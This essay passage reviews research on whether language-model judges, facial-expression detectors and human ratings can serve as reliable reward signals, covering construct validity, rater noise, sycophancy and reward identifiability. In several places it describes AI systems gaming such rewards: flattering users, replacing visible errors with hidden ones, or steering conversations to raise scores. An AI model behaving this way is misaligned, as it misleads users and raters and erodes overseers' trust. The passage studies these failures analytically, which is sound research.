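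Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 940 people and two OpenAI models rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's, despite clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions higher than people did, and bad ones lower. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

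Stretching alone might do little harm to a reward detector, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The clumping is worse, because training doesn't favor either of two actions with the same score, even if people see a large difference between them.

Models can also judge an action as people do while attributing different motives to the person who took it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales, and five models did the same. The models mostly ranked the doctor's choices as people did, with reporting above silence.

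But the models judged motives differently from people. In the smaller group, people rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of -0.01 points). All five models rated the doctor who reported it as keener to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated that doctor's motives as more hostile, by 0.66 points, while the models showed no consistent change. In four of the five models, ratings of hostile motives were less strongly associated with ratings of bad character than they were in people. Ratings were often near the top of the scale, which can distort this comparison. Still, a detector with this pattern might overrate the friendliness of someone who reports a colleague out of spite.

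Asking the model to explain itself may not expose the difference. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models give sophisticated moral justifications that don't match their choices.

### Unusual cases

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most of them test whether models match people on carefully curated scenarios. Schröder and colleagues tried something harder. They changed a few words in each of their 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal, and 374 people rated either the old or the new versions from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Here are four of the changes, with the average ratings before and after:

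| Original action | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | -2.94 → 0.48 | -3.90 → -3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour | an elderly mosquito | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | food for one's children | 2.56 → -0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

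People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and the two larger models' by about 1.2. Correlations between the models' ratings and people's, which had been nearly perfect, fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

One would expect this pattern from a judge that recognises the wording of a familiar scenario, and it's the best evidence here for Armstrong's view. But GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and the other three were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama 3.1 trained on psychology experiments. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well account for the mosquito.

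Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, used somewhat stronger models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked six models and some members of the public to pick out the morally important features of a scenario, weigh them and reach a conclusion. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public on any question. GPT-4o had the biggest lead in picking out the important features, which works out to winning about 58% of its comparisons with the human answers. (The researchers had also helped the human side by choosing the best of four to six answers to each scenario.)

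The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. Several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the important facts here. Writers of published scenarios have usually removed the irrelevant facts already, but nobody does this for the situations a detector judges in use.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how models extend a value to new cases. A model reads about a user who keeps choosing one kind of AI tool over another. For example, the chosen tools always avoid harm and write formally, while the rejected ones are fair and write informally. Caring about avoiding harm and liking formal writing would explain the user's choices equally well. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding tool that writes informally or a fair tool that writes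 formally.

This is a small version of the problem in *Magical Categories*. Across nine models and more than 100,000 questions, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Going from 5 examples to 40 made no real difference, as expected, since every extra example had the same ambiguity. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

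The test is harder than most real data, in which a value and a surface feature rarely coincide every time. It also isn't obvious that "avoids harm" is always the better guess, since people sometimes just like formal writing. The human volunteers who checked the questions already knew which value the user held, so their results aren't a fair comparison. The models learned from examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model learns by adjusting its weights. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched them up accurately. They had trouble inferring an unnamed value from choices, as a reward model trained on clicks has to do. Writing "avoid harm" in a rubric removes that part of the problem.

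### Same dilemma, different wording

A detector's verdict should change when a text's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts survive rewording, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault.

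Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Chance could explain this, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. Most flips were in ambiguous cases. When a model had blamed only the other party, its verdict changed 8.9% of the time across all the rewrites.

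In one dilemma, the narrator questioned their girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed the narrator.

The way the question was asked mattered about as much as the point of view. Having the model explain itself before giving a verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered dilemmas, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt flipped 22.5%. When the models responded freely without instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model sorted this free-form advice into verdicts, so some of that 55% is probably sorting error. Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, with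 an overall flip rate of 19.4%.

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models say "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation is logically the same. Such a model could say "no" to someone who asks whether to leave a job and also to someone in the same position who asks whether to stay. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on trolley-type dilemmas, and even the best matched the human majority only 59% of the time. But people disagree a lot about these dilemmas, so the majority view is a weak standard.

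Newer models' ratings seem steadier. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotion to descriptions of actions and measured how much models' moral ratings changed on a seven-point scale. With negative emotion, the small model Llama-3.1-8B's ratings changed by three points or more in over 20% of cases, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash rarely changed much. But the human raters seemed to treat distress as part of the circumstances, perhaps as an excuse. If they were right, a rating that never changes is also a mistake.

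### From answering questions to supplying rewards

Part of Barnett's argument still holds. Engineers can now ask a language model for happiness in words, and it will usually interpret the request as they intended. The smiley face example is therefore much less plausible as a prediction about what a language model would *say*.

A detector that asks a language model whether something is good consists of the model, a particular prompt, and a rule for turning the reply into a number. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 35% of verdicts on unaltered dilemmas changed across three reasonable ways of asking for a verdict. Designers have to pick one way of asking, and an accuracy figure for one prompt may not hold for another.

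The cases in these studies also came from forum users, psychologists and philosophers, hardly any of whom were trying to raise a model's score, as training pushes a policy to do. Suppose a judge condemns a bad action when it is described plainly, but each retelling has an independent 10% chance of winning approval. After 20 retellings, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. Yet a judge that is right 90% of the time on such an action would score well in any of the studies above.

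None of these studies tested judgments of whether people in a strange situation were doing well, which is closer to what Hibbard's detector would have to score. Most also used people's ratings as the standard, and those ratings can be odd. In one of Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios, somebody helps a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. The human raters gave this an average of +1.76, on the ethical side of the scale, so a model that agreed with them would have counted as accurate.

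## Whether smiles, approval and ratings measure what is intended

Psychologists faced the problem of an unreliable standard long before anyone trained a reward model. They wanted to test for anxiety or intelligence but had no certain measure of either to check a new test against.

### Construct validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called an attribute of this kind a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Their main example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but calling it a test of anxiety is open to dispute because it might measure academic ambition instead.

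Further studies can distinguish anxiety from ambition. A correlation between the test and friends' ratings of how tense a student is would support anxiety, and a near-zero correlation with the student's career aims would count against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships a "nomological network", and they thought an interpretation that fitted it was "at best adopted, never demonstrated". People who mean different things by a word will expect different relationships. If one person counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can persuade one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Designers will have the same trouble with "friendliness" if they haven't chosen between momentary approval and considered judgement.

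Human judgement isn't automatically the better measure. In another of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and a pencil-and-paper test might be just as good a guide. By the same reasoning, people can come to trust a measure more than the standard it was first checked against. They first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with touch, but now they trust the thermometer over their hands. So a friendliness detector that disagrees with its raters isn't necessarily wrong, although showing that it was right would require other evidence.

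Cronbach and Meehl also discussed coaching pupils for a test. If the pupils' schoolwork improves along with their scores, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual ability, but if only the scores rise, it has little. Training a policy against a detector is like this coaching, but on a much larger scale.

### A table for a friendliness detector

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned these ideas into a table of correlations. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with independent ways of measuring the same trait. It has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits. Every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, so the table needs at least two traits and two methods.

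Suppose a team wants to know whether its detector measures friendliness or flattery. It uses one language model to score 200 replies for both traits. A month later, a panel interviews the users and rates the same replies for both traits. The numbers below are invented, and those in brackets show how closely each measure's scores match when the team repeats it.

| | Model: friendliness | Model: flattery | Panel: friendliness | Panel: flattery |
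|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: friendliness | (0.90) | | | |
| Model: flattery | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Panel: friendliness | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Panel: flattery | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.82) |

Campbell and Fiske's four checks give these results for the friendliness score:

1. The two measures of friendliness should clearly agree. They do, at 0.45.
2. They should agree better than measures that share neither trait nor method. They don't, because the model's friendliness score has a correlation of 0.50 with the panel's rating of flattery.
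3. They should agree better than measures of different traits that share a method. They don't, because the model's two scores have a correlation of 0.75.
4. The traits should be related in the same way whichever method the team uses. They aren't: the model treats friendliness and flattery as nearly the same thing (0.75), and the panel doesn't (0.20).

Taken with the rest of the table, the 0.45 suggests that the detector responds to flattery at least as much as to friendliness. A team that reported only the 0.45 would probably conclude that its detector was a decent start.

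Ratings don't always measure the trait they are meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test of each trait. Ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with the word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test's low reliability (0.28) explains part of the low correlation, but not why the ratings of courtesy and honesty were so alike. Perhaps the children were mostly rating how much they liked each other.

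The methods also have to be independent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) studied language models' personalities with such a table, and used human ratings as its main standard because AI judges might share biases with the models they were judging. Two AI judges that agree may therefore count as little more than one method.

Consistency is an even weaker sign of validity. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges. Two of them, both in commercial use, scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, which scored 0.945 for staying steady when only surface features changed, but 0.319 for responding when the quality they were judging changed.

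### What a smile indicates

Faces are the most studied of the signals that Hibbard's original detector would have read. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research and sets four conditions for inferring an emotion from a face. People must reliably make the expression when they feel the emotion, they must rarely make it otherwise, the pattern must hold across situations and cultures, and the person must really be in that emotional state.

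The review drew on an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, covering happiness and five other emotions. The average correlation between an emotion and its expected expression was 0.32, and people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with crinkled eyes, which supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

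Most studies didn't report how often people make a facial expression without feeling the emotion associated with it, and a detector's accuracy depends heavily on that rate. Suppose someone is happy in 30 of every 100 moments, and smiles in 20% of the happy moments and 10% of the rest. That person smiles in 6 happy moments and 7 others, so only 46% of the smiles occur when the person is happy. If the person smiled in just 2% of the other moments, the figure would be 81%.

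Barrett and colleagues also pointed out that researchers have no certain way to know what someone feels. Researchers instead compare faces with self-reports, observers' guesses or their own assumptions about what a film clip makes people feel, so a study of faces has the same problem as the psychiatrist's rating.

Psychologists still disagree about whether emotions reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found average effects of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones, and a correlation of 0.30 between the strength of the emotion and of the expression. They concluded that emotions don't reliably occur with these expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that the same results were robust evidence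 that they do, because the association was up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology.

Both sides have a point, because they judge the correlation by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a theory about why people smile. But it means the two measures share only 9% of their variation (0.30 squared), which is very little for a machine that has to score one person at one moment.

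### Better detectors of faces

The best case for face-reading comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, whose lead author works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition software. They collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. From a single viewer's face, their model's predictions of how viewers felt on average had a correlation of 0.26 with the real answers in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When they averaged many viewers' faces, these rose to 0.70 and 0.80, after corrections for sampling noise. (The researchers had told people to use their faces expressively, which probably helped.)

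Faces contain a good deal of information about which videos are funny or sad, but much less about how a particular viewer feels. Averaging expressions across people removes only the quirks that differ between them. If everyone in an office smiles at the manager's bad jokes, the average smile will still wrongly suggest that the jokes are funny.

In an example of distribution shift from the same study, a model fitted to American faces failed on Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01. The Japanese participants made similar expressions, but many were less intense. When the researchers rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country, the correlation rose to 0.67. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, likewise found that spontaneous expressions are broadly consistent across cultures but differ in strength and frequency. The improvement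 is encouraging, but only 61 people took part in Japan. The correction also required Japanese recordings and someone to suspect a problem first.

Rescaling a detector's scores doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) recorded 163 Dutch speakers describing times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, and analysed the moments the speakers considered most expressive. Five emotions, including admiration, had no distinctive facial pattern among the movements studied. Smiling did not distinguish nine others, including hope and gratitude. People smiled in 80% of the clips about tenderness and 82% of those about schadenfreude, pleasure at somebody else's misfortune. A smile detector would reward both about equally, although only tenderness is friendly.

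The software had trouble even describing the faces, agreeing acceptably with a trained human coder on 10 of 25 facial movements. Because there was only one coder, it's hard to know whether the software or the coder was wrong when they disagreed.

Unhappiness may be harder to see than happiness. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, from 2026, people's ratings of their own joy correlated strongly with positive expressions, but ratings of their sadness did not correlate significantly with negative ones. The videos may have been too mild to produce visibly sad faces, but people are often mildly sad. Hibbard wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness, so a machine whose detector had this weakness would be worst at noticing the people it was supposed to help most.

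Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, tracked faces in three dimensions and found that spontaneous smiles are consistently smaller and slower than posed ones, so a detector with a good enough camera might catch some fakes. But a better camera won't help if the labels are wrong. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers confuse three questions: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately observers guess the feeling, and how observers respond to the look of a face regardless of the feeling. One of the networks in Cowen and colleagues' study was trained on 342,546 ratings that English speakers in India gave to faces in YouTube clips. Such labels can teach a network which faces look joyful to raters, but not whether the people in the clips felt joy.

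### What ratings record

Most current detectors learn from approval instead of faces, and the usual worry is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

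More recent evidence weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured agreement in three sets of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than the rejected ones. In one of them, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and their choice was the single most agreeable answer just 5.3% of the time. (That number is hard to interpret alone, because answers can tie.)

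The average can be modest even when the problem is serious. Users are often right, and then the agreeable answer is also the correct one. The cases that matter are those where the user is wrong, and if they are a small share of the total, they may barely affect the average.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that raters could reward sycophancy even if they don't enjoy flattery, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mark down an answer that corrects it. If this is the main cause, telling raters to be stricter about flattery won't help much, and designers need raters who know the subject.

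Raters also respond to presentation. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged a human's and an AI's notes on offensive wording. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with each about 72% of the time. But when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% the human's, apparently because of the style and structure of the AI's notes. This preference did no harm here because the two sets were about equally accurate, but a detector trained on the overall choices could learn to use style as a proxy.

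*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected labels suggested by an AI and found a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved effort. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference. People with more negative attitudes to AI made more corrections, including more unnecessary ones.

These limits could make people look worse at spotting errors after a model has trained on their ratings. Suppose a model's answers contain 40 wrong sums and 60 subtle mistakes in reasoning. If raters notice 90% of the wrong sums and 10% of the reasoning mistakes, they catch 42 of the 100 errors. If training then removes the wrong sums but not the reasoning mistakes, they will catch only 6 of the remaining 60. The answers have improved and the raters are as skilled as before, but their approval is now much weaker evidence that an error-prone answer is sound. It would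 be worse if the model learned to replace visible errors with hidden ones, because ratings would rise without the answers improving.

### How often raters disagree

A rater's preference between the same two answers can change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

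To estimate this noise, suppose each rater has a stable preference for one answer in each pair, and each choice matches it with probability p, independently on the two days. A rater's two choices agree when both match the preference or neither does, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. On these assumptions, a detector that perfectly captured every rater's stable preferences would still predict only 80% of their choices. The sample is small, so the true ceiling could easily be several points higher or lower, but an accuracy of 78% on such data might be close to the best possible. The researchers responded by testing models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better".

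Unlike random noise, systematic errors in ratings don't average out over many comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that raters' temporary states bias their choices in this way. Pooling raters with different preferences also causes mathematical problems, even if each rater is consistent.

People also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators applied a written definition of it to 48 exchanges, and pairs of them gave the same verdict 86.1% of the time. But annotators who mostly use one label will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' alpha was 0.67 for sycophancy and only 0.46 for whether the user had given a cue that invited agreement, although two of the three had helped to write the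 paper. A team that wants to show that its friendliness detector isn't measuring flattery therefore needs to validate its measure of flattery too.

### Dividing up the variance

A correlation table shows that method matters, and *generalisability theory*, which Cronbach and others set out in 1972, provides a way to estimate how much. It treats any score as one draw from all the possible scores from other raters, wordings or days. Raters, wordings and days are each a *facet*. The analyst collects scores for every combination of rater, wording and day, then works out how much of the variance, the spread in the scores, comes from each facet and from combinations of them. For a friendliness detector, most of the variance should come from differences between the replies. If rewording the rubric changed the ranking of the replies, a large share of the variance would come from the combination of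 reply and wording.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the method to language models' stated preferences, not to a detector. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, in five question formats with five repeats each. Three models gave too many unusable answers, which left five for the main analysis. Of the variance that separated one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the question format. (This was 18.6% of the total variance. The part that stayed the same across formats was 2.7%.)

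The same components show how far a set of results would carry over to new formats and repeats:

G = m / (m + i/n + e/(n × r))

Here m is the variance in models' preferences that holds across formats (0.0279), i is the variance that changes with the format (0.1963), and e is the variance between repeats (0.3279). With n = 5 formats and r = 5 repeats, G is 0.348, where 1 would mean that the results carried over perfectly. Doubling the repeats raises G to 0.378, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. G is also an average across outcomes that differ widely. When each outcome was analysed separately, preferences about human oversight scored 0.894 and those about weight deletion scored zero.

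Hung's percentages may not hold for reward detectors, but the arithmetic applies to any score that depends on how the question is asked. If the format is the main source of error, a designer with money for more labels will gain more by adding a different format than by repeating the same question. The new format has to be independent of the old one, since G would also be high if every format rewarded flattery.

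## What can be proved about detectors and about tests of them

More labels would help with noisy raters, but some faults in a detector would remain even with unlimited labels. Two detectors can make the same prediction about every choice a rater will ever face and still train different policies. The data then doesn't identify the right detector, and a better training method can't fix that.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when this ambiguity matters. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data and ask whether every function in a group would lead to the same policy. If so, the ambiguity is harmless. Otherwise, the designers need a different kind of data.

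### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so comparing answers to the same prompt can't show whether a detector adds the same amount to all their scores. A detector could add 5 points to the score of every answer to a cheerful user, subtract 5 from the score of every answer to a grieving one, and fit the labels exactly as well as before.

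This does no harm to a chatbot that only answers the prompts it is given, because every possible answer to a prompt gains or loses the same amount. It matters if the policy can influence which prompts come next. An assistant scored at every turn of a long conversation would gain 10 points a turn by steering users away from their grief. Hibbard's machine would always have such influence, because its actions change the situations its detector scores later.

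Detectors that rank all outcomes in the same order can also produce different policies. Suppose a conversation can leave someone much better off, slightly better off or no better off. One detector scores these outcomes 10, 6 and 0, and another scores them 10, 4 and 0. The policy can give a routine reply that always leaves the person slightly better off, or a candid one with an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. The candid reply averages 5 points on both detectors, so the routine reply scores higher on the first detector and lower on the second. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a ranking isn't enough information when actions have uncertain results.

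Inconsistent raters can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. If raters choose A over B 82% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of about 1.5 between the scores, and 95% implies about 2.9. A perfectly consistent rater would choose A every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise, covering every possible stretch of behaviour, would determine the reward for everything that can happen in that environment. But they stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real raters also waver because they are tired or can't follow an answer, and anyone applying the formula would mistake that for a small difference in quality.

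### When honesty and flattery always occur together

The proof also requires raters to see every kind of comparison, and real training data can easily leave out the important ones. Suppose every honest answer is also flattering, and every dishonest one is unflattering. This could happen if the users had mostly done good work, so that the truth was pleasant to hear. If raters choose the honest, flattering answer 88% of the time, that implies a gap of 2 points.

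Three detectors fit this data equally well. One gives 2 points for honesty, another gives 2 points for flattery, and a third gives 1 point for each. They part on the first user whose work is bad, such as the would-be restaurant owner whose business plan contains an arithmetic error:

| Detector | Honest and flattering (training) | Neither (training) | Points out the error | Praises the plan | Predicted share of raters who choose the honest answer |
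|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Flattery | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Half and half | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A million more comparisons like those in training wouldn't distinguish the three detectors, because all three predict 88% for each comparison. Any two weights that add up to 2 would give the same prediction, including 5 for honesty and −3 for flattery. The network's inductive bias determines which pair it learns.

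A couple of hundred comparisons that separate honesty from flattery would give a decent estimate of their weights. If raters who see the flawed business plan choose the honest answer 73% of the time, the honesty weight must be 1 point higher than the flattery weight. Since the weights add up to 2, they are 1.5 and 0.5. This example identifies exactly which cases would rule out rival detectors, whereas counting possible concepts shows only that such detectors exist.

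Someone still has to suspect that the detector might confuse honesty with flattery, and there may be many other pairs of qualities that nobody has thought to separate. The new comparisons also reflect what raters prefer, which may not be what the designers intended. A detector with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would describe those raters correctly but still reward a policy for flattery.

### A change of surroundings

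A detector can also be right about one environment and wrong about another. Suppose half of a companion robot's jokes make people laugh and the other half make them wince. The robot's designers infer its reward from the behaviour of an expert entertainer, whose choices depend on how well jokes go on average. The designers can't distinguish a reward of 1 for either reaction from a reward of 11 for a laugh and −9 for a wince, because both average 1.

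The robot then moves to a hospital ward where 90% of jokes make people wince. If a laugh and a wince each earn 1 point, a joke is still worth 1 point and the robot keeps joking. If a laugh earns 11 points and a wince earns −9, a joke is worth −7 points on average and the robot should stop.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data depends only on how well each action turns out on average, they can construct a reward function that fits it perfectly and takes any chosen values wherever the consequences of actions have changed. The result requires a reward that depends on what happens after an action as well as on the action itself, as it does for a detector that watches people's reactions. Asking raters to compare a laugh with a wince directly would fix the joke example, but even unlimited comparisons in the original environment would leave the reward undetermined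 for reactions that never occurred there.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn from perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour. They split the person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. Behaviour depends on both, so someone who keeps smoking after saying they want to quit may want to quit and be weak-willed, or may want to smoke and be making excuses.

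If the planner can be anything at all, every reward function fits. For example, these three explanations fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner ignores wants and just produces the behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always picks the worst option.

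Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three above add only a few lines to a program for the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds hardly any code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what somebody values from its exact opposite.

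They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the silly ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such effect. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by arguments, not a proven result, and the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.

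People do work out what others want, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which behaviour alone can't supply. For a friendliness detector, one such assumption might be that people who say they regret a choice usually mean it. A language model may well learn these assumptions from human writing, much as Hibbard expected an intelligent machine to learn to classify as people do. The theorem doesn't rule that out, but it means that a good fit to behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to show that the model has learned the right assumptions.

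### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

Training usually pools the choices of many anonymous raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the detector. In its example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme that helps low-income students pay for college.

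Suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from an answer that mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the assistant should mention the grant. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, and a Bradley-Terry detector will score that answer about 1.4 points higher, however many comparisons it is trained on.

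No other method could reliably get the right answer from the same data. If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the assistant should leave the grant out. Every customer would still click as before, so any method that uses only the clicks must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible for any deterministic method, even with unlimited comparisons.

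They also prove that when raters see every pair equally often, the standard method ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives, instead of by average benefit. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the data also includes C and D, two worse drafts of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, D, and everyone else ranks them B, C, D, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 80% because everybody prefers it to C and D. The detector will score B above A although most raters prefer A. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

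Pooling is harmless if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. For a friendliness detector, this would mean that people disagree equally about every answer, which is implausible when some answers give advice about money, religion or grief.

Hidden context had a measurable effect on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A detector trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The rate was 3.7% for a detector trained only on the harmlessness labels, but that detector was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained a detector to output a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of the range. This reduced the rate of harmful preferences from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness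 fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

When raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be undecided, they may form two groups with firm opposing views, or they may have clicked at random because neither answer made sense. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the cause can't be determined from anonymous forced choices. The right response is to average the choices in the first case, personalise the detector in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

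Two inexpensive changes to data collection solve the problem. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking each rater the same question twice makes it possible to measure lasting disagreement, which is twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts themselves. Suppose two raters disagree 50% of the time and raters contradict themselves 32% of the time, as in the small study that repeated its comparisons after three days. Lasting disagreement is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no lasting differences and 1 means two firm camps. The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the stable preference behind both, so it would fail if raters remembered their first answers.

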